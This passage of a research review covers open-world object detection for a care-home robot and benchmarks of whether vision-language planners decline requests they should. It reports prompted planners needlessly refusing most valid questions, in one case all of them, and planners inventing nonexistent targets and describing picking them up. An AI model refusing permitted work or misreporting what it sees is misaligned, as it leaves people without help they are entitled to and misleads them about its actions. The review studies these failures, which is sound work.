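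Reversing the order, so that boxes with a lower "not known" score came first, raised the share found to 37.6%. The third version has a separate component that ignores categories and predicts how well each box fits whatever is inside it. Keeping the 100 best-fitting boxes raised the share to 43.5% but lowered accuracy on known objects by about one point.

Recall alone gives little information about false alarms. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a detector can raise its unknown recall by producing more "unknown" boxes, so the test limits the number of boxes per image. The limit of 100 is still a lot for a robot that means to ask a nurse about each one. Part of NEST's lead comes from labelling more of its 100 boxes "unknown". When its designers gave it the same number of "unknown" boxes as each competitor, it found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects, a solid but smaller improvement.

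NAN-SPOT, the other 2026 system from the same group, adds a small module to a trained detector without changing the detector itself. The module takes minutes to train on a few hundred images. It estimates whether a box holds any object, using the detector's confidence, the strength of its internal activations, and the size and position of the box. If a box probably holds an object but the detector has low confidence in every category, NAN-SPOT labels the object unknown. Zhang, Lu and Betz compared NAN-SPOT with four detectors from 2022 to 2024 on COCO-Open, their own set of 890 photographs with 1,853 unknown objects.

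| Detector | Unknown objects missed | Wrong known labels on unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 86.5% | 3,755 |
| CAT | 90.4% | 4,131 |
| PROB | 62.4% | 1,855 |
| Hyp-OW | 62.5% | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 60.8% | 308 |

The second column averages over several thresholds for how closely the box must fit, so it is not comparable with the M-OWODB figures. PROB and NAN-SPOT miss almost the same share of unknown objects, but PROB gives an unknown object a known label six times as often. That difference matters more for the care-home robot, because it can put an inhaler in the bin if it mislabels it, but leaves it on the table if it misses it.

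NEST can also place an unknown object in a broader group, such as "animal" or "furniture". With 60 categories known and 20 unknown, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, or about 27% of all unknown objects. A broad group might be enough for a robot to decide whether to ask. For example, identifying an object as an electronic device gives the robot a good reason to keep it out of the dishwasher.

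### Outlining objects without naming them

Class-agnostic segmentation outlines objects without assigning them to categories. A segmentation model such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes a point or a rough box on an image and returns the outline of the object there. To cover a whole table, developers can give it a grid of points and remove the duplicate outlines. The model outlines both the inhaler and the cup because their edges and surfaces look like those of separate things.

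An image does not settle what counts as one object. A point on the inhaler could refer to the metal canister, the whole device, or the device together with the napkin under it. When tracking an object through a video, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) handles this ambiguity by predicting three outlines and keeping the one with the highest confidence score. Human annotators have the same difficulty. Zhang, Lu and Betz dropped photographs of soup from their test set because nobody could say whether each piece of carrot was an object.

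An outline also doesn't show whether the object is familiar. The robot gets outlines for the cup, the inhaler and perhaps the pattern on the tablecloth, and it needs another method to decide which to ask about. Developers therefore tend to use segmentation as one part of a larger system. For example, OW-Rep, another open-world detector, uses SAM's outlines to tighten the boxes around unknown objects.

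### Comparing the table with an empty table

If a robot always works in the same place, its developers can photograph the empty workspace and have the system treat anything extra as an object. *Identifying the Unknown* (Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) describes such a system, AnomNOVIC, built for NICOL, a robot with a humanoid upper body, a camera in each eye and a table in front of it.

To collect training pictures, they turned NICOL's head through a grid of positions and took 7,500 photographs of the bare table with varied lighting and arm positions. Nobody had to label them, because the robot's joint angles and camera calibration were enough to calculate where the table's edges fell in each picture. The system then works in two stages. A masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild pictures from which some patches are missing, finds the objects, and a classifier names them:

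1. In training, software pastes between 2 and 25 pictures of objects onto each photograph of the empty table and hides up to 30% of the patches. The network has to output the table without the objects, so it learns to paint them out.
2. The network also outputs two maps, one of the table area and one of the places where something does not belong.
3. At work, the camera sees a table with an inhaler on it and the network outputs the same table without one. The system compares the two pictures pixel by pixel and marks the areas that differ strongly.
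4. It merges these areas with the map of things that don't belong and draws a box around each. The two sources make up for each other's weaknesses, since the comparison has trouble with grey and white objects and the map tends to fuse neighbouring ones.
5. It cuts out each box and passes it to the classifier, NOVIC.

Most open-vocabulary classifiers choose a name from a supplied list, but NOVIC generates the name itself. According to *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024), it converts the picture into a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that places an image close to text describing it. A decoder trained only on text then turns the embedding into a noun. NOVIC covers about 43,000 nouns. YOLOE, the only other detector in the comparison that needs no list from the user, has a built-in vocabulary of 4,585 tags.

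For the main test, the Hamburg team arranged 28 objects from 17 categories in 117 scenes and photographed each scene from five head positions. A smaller test used 48 rarer objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier, in 38 images. The main test is scored by average precision, a single measure that reflects both missed objects and false boxes.

| Test | AnomNOVIC (best version) | Best competitor |
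|---|---|---|
| Find the object, any name or none | 91.2% | Not compared |
| Find and name it, no list supplied | 49.8% | 23.7% |
| Find and name it, list supplied | 66.7% | 27.8% |
| Find and name rarer objects (accuracy) | 82.6% | 14.2% |

AnomNOVIC found nearly all the objects on the table but named them much less accurately. The accuracy on rarer objects is higher than in the rows above it, but it was scored differently, with a separate grade for close answers, and covers only 310 objects. On a second version of the main test, which kept some familiar clutter in the workspace, the best scores rose to 57.7% without a list and 72.5% with one.

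The best versions use SAM to refine the boxes. This raised the score for finding objects only from 88.2% to 91.2%, but from 49.7% to 69.5% when boxes had to fit more closely, so SAM mostly tightened boxes around objects that the autoencoder had already found. Tight boxes matter for a gripper. The autoencoder works on a picture only 224 pixels wide, in which a typical test object is about 14 pixels across, so an error of one pixel on each side is serious.

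AnomNOVIC treats every object on the table as an anomaly, familiar or not, and NOVIC labels each one with a noun. NOVIC has no "I don't know this" output that could prompt a robot to ask a human. A developer could have the robot ask whenever the noun is missing from its list of things to clear. This would work if NOVIC labelled an inhaler "inhaler", but fail if it labelled it "bottle" and bottles were on the list.

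The method also depends on the workspace staying the same. Allgeuer and colleagues showed it working with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, after they collected new training pictures there. They say the training pictures must cover the normal variation of the place. A care home that changes its tablecloths would presumably need pictures of each one, and a pill box left on the table during training would be treated as part of the background.

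### Open-vocabulary detectors and the words nobody supplied

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) explains that a detector trained on a large part of the internet still meets unknown objects, because it can only choose from the list of words it is given. The detector converts each word and each region of the image into embeddings, then gives each region the label whose embedding is closest. If the list contains only the care-home robot's six names, the inhaler gets the nearest one, even though the underlying model might have identified it correctly with "inhaler" on the list.

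One test ran each image twice, first with all the test's category names on the list and then without the names of anything in the image, so that any label in the second run was wrong. Six image classifiers each processed 50,000 photographs. The published counts imply that, at a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run, the classifiers accepted between 53% and 69% of the wrong answers from the second. Seven detectors produced between 20 and 300 wrong boxes per image, and with the same kind of threshold, at best about one accepted box in five was correct. Unlisted objects are rarer in real homes than in this test, so a larger share of accepted answers would be correct there, but that rarity would not make the systems better at rejecting unlisted objects.

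Two remedies did not work well. The first is to add nonsense words such as "braxl" to the list, in the hope that unlisted objects will match them instead of real categories. Adding 2,500 nonsense words cut the wrong identifications made by a classifier called ImageBind from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy on listed objects fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Similarly, adding 100 random embeddings removed every wrong box from a detector called Detic, but reduced its correct detections from 14,670 to 371. The second remedy is to list far more real words. Miller and colleagues found that as the list grew, the classifiers got worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones.

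Developers have replaced most of those detectors with models such as Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3. Newer tests still show that detection depends strongly on wording. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to place objects on photographs of roads, and detection rates differed between prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Position also mattered in one scene, where Grounding DINO often found an object in its original position but had great difficulty finding objects in the lower right corner.

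In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), sixteen participants tried to describe objects so that Grounding DINO or Detic would find them, with up to five attempts each. This was almost trivial for familiar objects, but they failed 43% of the time for six unusual parts from a construction kit. The participants could see the objects, whereas a care-home robot's developers have to write their list of words before the resident puts anything on the table.

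SAM 3 addresses the forced label. Earlier designs used each candidate box to determine both where an object is and whether the named thing is in the image at all. SAM 3 has a separate component, the presence token, that estimates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in the image. It multiplies every box's score by that probability, so if someone asks for a bottle and the image contains none, all the boxes should score low. Its developers also trained it on "hard negatives", names of things that are absent but plausible, such as a word for something similar to what the image shows.

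Carion and colleagues use a correlation score to measure how well a model judges whether an object is present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In shorter training runs, the presence token raised this score from 0.77 to 0.82, while 30 hard negatives per image raised it from 0.44 to 0.68, which suggests that the training examples matter more than the architecture. The full SAM 3 model scores 0.82 and people score 0.94. If half of the questions were about absent objects and the errors split evenly, the model would be wrong 9% of the time and people 3%. On the main measure, which combines presence with the quality of the outlines, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier model and 72.8 for people.

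This is real progress for checking whether there is a bottle on the table, but the robot has to name the object first. With a perfect presence score and the original six words, SAM 3 would correctly report no bottle and return nothing for the inhaler. The robot would no longer throw the inhaler away, but it would not ask about it either. It could combine SAM 3 with a class-agnostic method and ask about any region that has an outline but matches none of the six words. *OOVDet* (2026), which tries to detect objects outside the supplied vocabulary, describes this problem as largely underexplored.

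### Hazards on the road

Researchers on automated driving have their own tests, because a vehicle needs to notice a mattress in its lane even if it cannot name it. They usually train a model on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 categories, and have it score every pixel for how anomalous it is. *SAFe* (2026) describes the two parts of a widely used test, SegmentMeIfYouCan, one with larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and the other with small obstacles on the road surface. The standard measure of false alarms, FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that the model flags when the threshold is set so that it flags 95% of the anomalous pixels.

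Recent models score well on FPR95, where lower is better. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.89% on the larger anomalies. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3% on a different test, Fishyscapes Static, and attributes much of its improvement over earlier models to fewer false alarms on ordinary background.

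The 2.89% and the 95% are shares of pixels, not objects, so both can mislead. In an image with two million normal pixels, 2.89% is about 58,000 pixels of false alarms, roughly sixteen times the area of a box on the road that covers 60 by 60 pixels. Whether the car brakes for these false alarms depends on where they lie and how the software groups them. Suppose a test contains one sofa of 95,000 pixels and ten bricks of 500 pixels each. A model that flags the whole sofa and none of the bricks reaches 95% while missing ten of the eleven hazards. A newer test, OoDIS, labels each anomaly separately, so researchers can count hazards instead of pixels.

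Here are the results from the different settings next to each other.

| Setting and system | Missed unknowns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single-object photographs, best of six classifiers in Miller and colleagues | 53% | 5% of correct answers rejected |
| Everyday scenes (COCO-Open), NAN-SPOT | 60.8% | Limited only by the cap of 100 boxes per image |
| Robot's table, AnomNOVIC | At most about 9% | Combined with misses in one score |
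| Road, larger anomalies, FPR95 | 5% of pixels, by definition | 2.89% of normal pixels |
| Road, Fishyscapes Static, FPR95 | 5% of pixels, by definition | 2.3% of normal pixels |

The figure for AnomNOVIC follows from its average precision of 91.2%, because average precision cannot exceed the share of objects found at the most permissive threshold. It covers all objects on the table, since the system does not separate known from unknown. Although the rows do not form a ranking, they suggest that the task is much easier for a system with a reliable picture of the normal scene, which favours robots that stay in one place.

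### Held-out categories and what the models have already seen

The unknown objects in these tests are things that researchers chose to leave out of the known categories. In one of NEST's tests, they include buses, couches and laptops. How hard an unknown object is to notice depends on how close it is to the known categories, so Montoya and colleagues divide their unknowns into near, far and farther. A care home would have its own mixture of unknown objects, which no published score covers.

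The "unknown" objects may also have appeared in the models' training data. M-OWODB allows them in the training photographs as long as they are unlabelled. NEST starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, which has a zebra category, so the network has learned to recognise zebras even though the detector has no label for them. Some other open-world detectors have even more prior exposure. SKDF learns from a vision-language model that was given the names of more than a thousand categories, and MEPU gets its examples of unknown objects from a segmentation model trained on all of COCO's training images. It is hard to find a common object that a model trained on internet-scale data has certainly never seen. A robot in use benefits from whatever its model has learned, but the test scores may be too optimistic for a device that has only just come onto the market.

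The labels in these tests also have gaps. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers do not agree on how to label unknown objects. COCO-Open relabels almost the same photographs as an older test set, COCO-Mixed, and raises the number of labelled unknowns from 433 to 1,853. COCO-Mixed had left out objects such as traffic cones. With the fuller labels, Hyp-OW's unknown recall fell from 48.7% to 37.5% and NAN-SPOT's from 48.1% to 39.2%, apparently because the first annotators had labelled the more noticeable objects, which the detectors also found more easily.

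## Tests of whether AI planners for robots decline when they should

Recognising an unfamiliar object helps little if the robot's planner, the part that decides what to do, goes ahead anyway. In many newer robots the planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes camera images and a person's words and writes an answer or a plan. Several research groups have tested such planners on requests they should decline. With ordinary prompts, the planners try to fulfil most of these requests. With a prompt that encourages declining, they decline far more often, but in tests that also included reasonable requests, they began to decline those too.

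### Requests that a robot should not simply carry out

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, first estimated how common such requests are. They showed 50 people videos filmed while moving through indoor scenes and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot there. Two annotators tried to answer each question from the video, and a third person settled disagreements. By this standard, 32.4% of the questions lacked the context needed for an answer. The participants made up questions about rooms they did not live in, so the share in a real home could be quite different. Mistaken requests are probably common in real homes too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, cite a memory experiment in which people misremembered where an object was about one time in seven.

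Wu and colleagues then built a benchmark, AbstainEQA, in which a model answers questions about a place from video or by exploring a simulated copy of it. It pairs 1,636 questions that the model should decline with 1,636 answerable ones from an older test. The questions to decline fall into five categories:

- False presupposition: someone asks what the teddy bear on the bed is made of, but there is no teddy bear.
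- Referential underspecification: someone asks what is on the white cabinet, and there are several white cabinets.
- Information unavailability: someone asks who put the vase on the table, but the video shows only the vase.
- Actionability limitation: someone asks what is inside a closed box, which the robot would have to open.
- Preference dependence: someone asks whether a painting is beautiful.

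*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboAbstention, a test that uses instructions instead of questions. The planner gets one photograph and one instruction and writes what it would do. The test covers eight reasons to decline. The object may be absent, several objects may fit the description, the wording may be too vague ("Move that over there"), or the choice may depend on the user's taste. The instruction may also be physically impossible to carry out, require a sense the robot lacks, contradict itself, or call for something already done, such as turning off a monitor that is off.

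Yeke and colleagues generated the instructions in three stages:

1. A VLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lists the objects in each of 1,250 photographs with their colour, size, state and location. It also lists some ordinary objects that are absent.
2. Fixed rules search the list for reasons to decline. Two red bowls, for example, make "the red bowl" ambiguous.
3. Software fills one of 171 sentence templates with the result, giving "pick up the red bowl".

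Keeping at most one instruction per category for each photograph left 6,069 instructions. Mistakes in the first stage carry over to later ones, so if the vision-language model misses a mug, the benchmark may treat a sensible request for it as impossible.

### Results with ordinary prompts

On AbstainEQA, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.79% of the questions it should have declined, while people declined 91.17%. GPT-5 declined 22.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.04%. On RoboAbstention, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, declined 16.5%, and GPT-5.4 declined 12.9%.

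These totals mix very different problems. Requests involving absent objects or false premises about the scene test whether the model has recognised what is in front of it, unlike a question about someone's favourite drink. The table gives the share of requests that models declined, by reason, and its averages are for the six main models in RoboAbstention.

| Reason to decline | AbstainEQA, best model | AbstainEQA, people | RoboAbstention, best model | RoboAbstention, average |
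|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object or other false premise | 39.7% | 94.2% | 75.2% | 41.3% |
| Requested state already holds | Not tested | Not tested | 28.5% | 11.6% |
| Several objects fit | 10.6% | 88.6% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Robot lacks the ability | 60.9% | 98.7% | 44.8% | 17.9% |
| Information is missing | 86.3% | 99.1% | Not a separate category | Not a separate category |
| Personal preference | 15.1% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 25.0% |

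Absent objects are among the easier cases, especially in RoboAbstention, where the VLM was told to choose objects that would be surprising in the scene, such as a rubber duck. A request for a cup in a kitchen without one might be harder to refuse. Results vary greatly between models. GPT-5.4 declined only 10.4% of requests for absent objects, and the robot-specific Gemini declined 31.7%, about half its rate on personal preferences.

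When several objects fit the request, the planners nearly always pick one. Yeke and colleagues used another model to sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. These arbitrary choices were the largest group, with 964 cases. In 430 cases, GPT-5.4 invented a target, such as a red card beside a box, and described picking it up. In 90, it chose a lookalike, such as a toy apple instead of a real one.

Making the models larger or having them reason for longer did not reliably make them decline more often. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions declined between 12% and 15% of the RoboAbstention instructions. When GPT-5.4 Mini used its highest reasoning setting, its rate fell from 14.2% to 9.8%. Wu and colleagues saw some improvement with size within a model family, but the rate for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL dropped from 31.3% to 21.7% when it reasoned first. Yeke and colleagues suggest that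 extra reasoning helps a model construct a workaround. These figures cover models available by May 2026, and later planners may behave differently.

### Prompts that encourage declining

Results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether a better prompt solves the problem. Yeke and colleagues told the planners that declining was acceptable, listed reasons to decline, and gave an example of each. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, this raised the rate for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview from 18.2% to 93.6% and for GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. Wu and colleagues also got large increases from prompting, but concluded that their models had become no better at judging which questions they could answer.

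A planner should decline every instruction in RoboAbstention, so one that refused all requests would score 100%. Yeke and colleagues do not report how often the planners refused valid instructions. The 93.6% score therefore does not show whether their prompts made the planners better at recognising which instructions to decline or just more likely to decline any instruction.

AbstainEQA can separate the two because half its questions are answerable. Wu and colleagues report recall, which is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and precision, which is the share of its refusals that were justified. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, these give the rate of needless refusals:

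needless refusals = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had a recall of 75.9% and a precision of 56.8% when a short prompt told it that some questions may require abstention. For every 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, it therefore declined about 134, about 76 of them correctly and about 58 needlessly.

*Semantic Flip* (2026) reports needless refusals more directly, on a subset of 380 AbstainEQA questions. The next table combines its results with rates calculated from Wu and colleagues' figures. HM-EQA is an agent that explores a simulated building before it answers. The last column shows justified refusals minus needless ones, so a system that declines every question or none scores zero.

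| System and prompt | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | 44.1% | 4.0% | 40 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 28.6% | 8.6% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 75.9% | 57.6% | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, list of reasons | 61.9% | 41.2% | 21 points |
| HM-EQA, ordinary | 27.2% | 20.7% | 7 points |
| HM-EQA, short prompt | 81.5% | 64.7% | 17 points |
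| HM-EQA, list of reasons | 99.5% | 100% | About zero |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, short prompt (subset) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 14 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, list of reasons (subset) | 95.3% | 87.4% | 8 points |

Prompting changed how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer but hardly changed its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its results on HM-EQA improved somewhat with the short prompt. With the longer prompt, the percentages imply that it declined all 184 answerable questions and 183 of the 184 unanswerable ones.

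F1, a common summary score that combines precision and recall, hides this failure. HM-EQA's F1 rose from 36.8% to 66.4% as the system went from declining some questions to declining almost all of them. On a test where a system should decline half the questions, declining all of them earns an F1 of 66.7%. The prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did barely better than that, scoring 67.5% on its subset.

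Needless refusals may still be worth accepting if mistakes are serious enough. Suppose a care-home robot gets 100 requests, 32 of them unanswerable, and behaves like Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the ordinary prompt, it wrongly goes ahead with 23 requests and declines 15. With the short prompt, it wrongly goes ahead with 8 and declines 63. Using the earlier penalties of 100 for a mistake and 12 for stopping, and assuming the robot handles everything else correctly, the totals are 2,480 for the ordinary prompt and 1,556 for the short one. A robot that declined all 100 requests would do better than either, with a total of 1,200.

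The planners that Yeke and colleagues tested are newer than the Qwen2.5 models and could be more selective when prompted. This would be fairly easy to check, because the scene descriptions already list objects that a robot could sensibly pick up. The benchmark counts refusing, asking a question and proposing to look around first as the same response. Nobody replies to the planner, unlike in physical trials where the robot receives help.

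### Training models to decline

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, gives much better results, but they seem to depend little on what the images show. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise questions it should decline, and it reached a recall of 83.3% with a precision of 89.1%. When they replaced the images with random ones, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.9%. A simple classifier that counted the words in the question and used no images also reached 85.9%.

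The fine-tuned model had mostly learned which words, such as "who", appear in unanswerable questions. In a real home, the right response depends on the scene. For example, "What colour is the cat?" is a reasonable question if there is a cat. The result also shows a weakness in AbstainEQA, because the wording of a question is often enough to predict the right response.

*Semantic Flip* tries to prevent this shortcut by changing only the question or only the video. In some examples, a language model rewrites an answerable question so that the video no longer contains the answer. In others, software finds the object that a question mentions and erases it from every frame. The question's wording is then identical to that of an answerable one, so it cannot reveal whether to decline. A small network learns from these examples to judge whether to decline, using the internal representations of an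 unchanged VLM.

On the AbstainEQA subset, the resulting system declined 81.6% of the unanswerable questions, but it also wrongly declined 47.9% of the answerable ones. This gap of 34 points is still much larger than the prompted models achieved on that subset. The system declined 88.1% of the questions with a false presupposition. *Semantic Flip* also reports an F1 of 95.6% on its own test, SpaceReject, in which a robot has to say where things are on a campus. Half of the unanswerable questions in SpaceReject concern absent objects, such as a printer that never appears in the recordings. Most of the others ask about things a camera cannot measure, such as the temperature of a laboratory, and a system might be able to identify those from their wording alone.

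### Models that output movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually cannot report a problem because it outputs only movements. If it fails to complete an impossible task, the failure alone doesn't show whether it held back or tried and missed. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) separates these cases by running each model twice from the same starting position in a simulator, once with a valid instruction and once with a conflicting one. It tests eight models on 1,413 conflicts, each with and without a prompt to check the instruction first. The conflicts include absent objects, false statements about position, physically impossible actions and self-contradictions.

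In the absent-object tests, the altered instruction named an object or destination that was not in the scene. The models still completed the original task in 64.3% of runs on average. GR00T N1.7 did so in 78.5%, compared with 93.8% when the instruction was valid. In effect, these models often carry out the familiar task that the scene suggests, whatever object the instruction names. If the care-home robot behaved this way, it might move a cup when asked to move something it could not see.

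Even when the models did not complete the original task, they usually still attempted it. Hou and colleagues examined failures where the same model had succeeded when given the valid instruction. Across the eight models, the arm still covered an average of 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, and the size of its movements fell by only 13% to 37%. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence". A benchmark that records only task completion could count these failed attempts as abstentions.

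The prompt to check the instruction reduced OpenVLA's completion of the original task under conflict by 5.4 percentage points, but it reduced success on valid tasks by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the reductions were 20.8 and 38.8 points. Both models became worse at valid tasks without becoming selectively more careful. RoboAbstention lacks this comparison with valid instructions, although these models process prompts very differently from a planner that writes text.

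*Do What?* (2025) trains a VLA to detect instructions with false premises and reply with a clarification or correction before it moves. Across eight robotic tasks, it reports a 97.56% improvement over baselines in detecting false premises and a 50.78% improvement in handling them successfully. Because the baselines were never trained to object, these gains give little indication of how often the robot would object to a valid instruction.

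### Searching for an object that is not there

A single photograph can show that an object is not on a table, but a robot has to search a room before it can say that the object is not there. VLN-NF tests the second case in simulated copies of real buildings. Su and colleagues took instructions to find an object in a particular room and had a language model replace the object with a plausible but absent one. A detector then checked every view of the room to confirm that the new object was absent. Each altered instruction was paired with its original, and a manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those checked. The main test has 718 pairs, so the object is present in half the episodes.

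A version of ROAM, Su and colleagues' own system, had the highest rate of correct decisions. It uses one model to reach the room and GPT-4o to direct the search inside it. It reached the right room in 62.6% of episodes, and in 41.4% of all episodes it also correctly reported whether the object was there. Once in the right room, it was correct about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DUET, an older navigation model to which Su and colleagues added a "not found" option, was correct 63% of the time once in the right room. It saw 69.5% of the room's objects on average, compared with ROAM's 82.8%, and tended to give up too early.

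The best system looks far worse on Su and colleagues' main score, at 6.1%. The score multiplies correct decisions by the share of the room's objects that the robot saw, then lowers the result if the search is longer or shorter than a reference route, halving it when the search is twice or half as long. This discourages lucky guesses, but it also means that the 6.1% is not the share of correct reports.

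When ROAM (here with GPT-3.5) wrongly reported that an object was missing, 55.7% of the errors arose because the robot had not reached the right room. Another 31.0% came from trouble recognising the object, and 13.3% from a poorly directed search. A robot that reports "there is no inhaler in the bedroom" should therefore also report which room it searched and how much of that room it saw, so that a nurse can spot a mistake.

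Unanswerable questions can also disrupt a search. In AbstainEQA's exploration test, an agent reached its target in 77.2% of episodes when the question was clear. When it should have declined the question, it reached the target in 61.4% and processed about 43% more images. Among 100 successful episodes, the unclear question made the route longer in 44 and shorter in 40. Some agents kept searching for evidence that did not exist, while others stopped before they had looked properly.

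### A visible object that the planner cannot name

The planner cannot identify the inhaler next to the cup, and none of the categories in AbstainEQA or RoboAbstention covers this problem. The inhaler is present, there is only one, and "clear the table" is a sensible instruction.

RoboAbstention could include such an object only by accident, because its instructions about visible objects depend on the names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them. If that model mistook an inhaler for a bottle, the benchmark would treat it as a bottle. AbstainEQA could even penalise the right response. Suppose an answerable question is "What is next to the cup?" and the reference answer is "an inhaler". If a model does not recognise the inhaler and declines to answer, the benchmark would count this as a needless refusal, although a wrong guess could be much worse for the resident.

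ConflictVLA-Bench, VLN-NF and SpaceReject test requests for objects that are absent, which is almost the reverse of failing to recognise an object that is present. If a nurse asks for an inhaler that is on the table and the robot mistakes it for a bottle, the robot may report that there is no inhaler, a response that would be correct in a test of absent objects but is wrong here.

A suitable test would mix familiar and unfamiliar objects, give the planner an ordinary instruction such as clearing the table, and score its decision on each object separately. With a familiar cup and an unfamiliar inhaler, for example, the planner should send the cup to the dishwasher and ask about the inhaler. Refusing the whole instruction would count as a failure, as would asking about every cup. The detection tests on everyday photographs already score objects individually, but they measure only whether a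 system labels an object "unknown", not whether a planner would act on that label.

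## Experiments with robots that can ask for help

Nobody answered the planners in the tests above, so those tests could not show whether asking helps robots complete more tasks. Robots do complete more tasks in experiments where someone answers. One kitchen robot completed 51% of its tasks alone and 76% when it could ask. However, the uncertainty in that experiment was about what people wanted, and the robot started from a written description of the objects in front of it. Later experiments use robots that work directly from camera images, but they mostly measure whether the robot would have asked at the right moment, with nobody there to answer.

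### Asking when more than one option remains

The kitchen result comes from KnowNo, the 2023 system in which Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a robot's plans. KnowNo has a language model choose the robot's next step as if it were answering a multiple-choice question:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and a person's instruction, then proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E for any step not listed.
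2. The model reads all five options and picks a letter. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios, removes the options with too little confidence.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks one of the remaining options, supplies the missing step if the answer is E, or halts the robot if none of them is right.

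Suppose someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If both options remain, the robot asks which bowl to use. Identifying the options by letter makes them comparable, because the probability a model gives to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

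In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. Some instructions used an unusual word for an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), some gave a vague number ("a few blocks"), and some left out which side of a bowl to put a block on. With a target of 85% success and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than five alternatives, including a robot that never asked for help and a model that simply output whether it was certain.

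Ren and colleagues also ran two tests on physical robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The planner knew only some of these preferences. The arm completed 38% of trials without help and 74% with it, against a target of 75%. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so somebody had to be available nearly all the time. In the other test, a mobile robot put away or threw out items in an office kitchen. It asked for help on 67% of its tasks, which raised its success rate from 51% to 76%.

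Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced human help by 10 to 24% compared with other methods, not with a robot that always asks. The main comparison was with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a target. For the physical tests, the researchers tuned this rule to plan as accurately as KnowNo. The tuned rule asked for help at 72% of sorting steps and in about 81% of kitchen tasks, 14 percentage points more than KnowNo in each case.

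The kitchen figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many questions helped. The planner's first choice was right in 62% of tasks, and with help the plan was right in 87%. If the two sets of trials were equally difficult, about 25 questions per 100 tasks corrected a wrong plan. The robot asked 67 questions per 100 tasks, so the other 42 or so made no difference, either because the first choice was already right or because the right answer was missing from the options. In 11 of every 100 tasks, the plan was right but the robot failed to complete the task, which a question about the plan could not have prevented.

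A weaker language model led to more questions instead of more mistakes. In a test of planning alone, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B. It still planned correctly 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%.

### When the description of the scene is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee requires correct answers from the person, which the experiments assumed, and a text that describes the objects correctly. Suppose the care-home robot uses KnowNo and its detector reports a cup and a bottle. The language model does not receive the image, so all its options concern a cup and a bottle. As with the candle holder, a single wrong option may remain, and the robot then acts on it without asking. If two options remained, the robot would ask the nurse about a bottle. She might look at the table and notice the mistake, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not let the person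 tell the robot about what it is seeing.

They propose including the vision system's uncertainty in the calibration, though this would not catch a detector's confident mistakes.

### Help triggers for movement models

A VLA has no written options to offer a person, but some VLAs produce movements one token at a time, as a language model produces text, and give each token a probability. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict when a VLA called π0-FAST needs help. It calculates four measures of uncertainty for every token, including how evenly the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. A small network takes the whole sequence of measures for one step, a short burst of movement, and outputs whether the robot should ask for help.

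They trained one version of the network on labels from an expert, who marked every step in which the robot's movement did not contribute to the task. They trained the other only on whether each run succeeded or failed, which is much easier to record. They also tried a conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score per step, and calibrated the threshold on the outcomes of whole runs.

A robot arm performed four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. The researchers recorded 160 runs in familiar conditions and 469 in which they had moved or turned objects and added some that were new to the model. The table shows how well each trigger matched the expert's step labels, and includes results from a separate analysis of timing.

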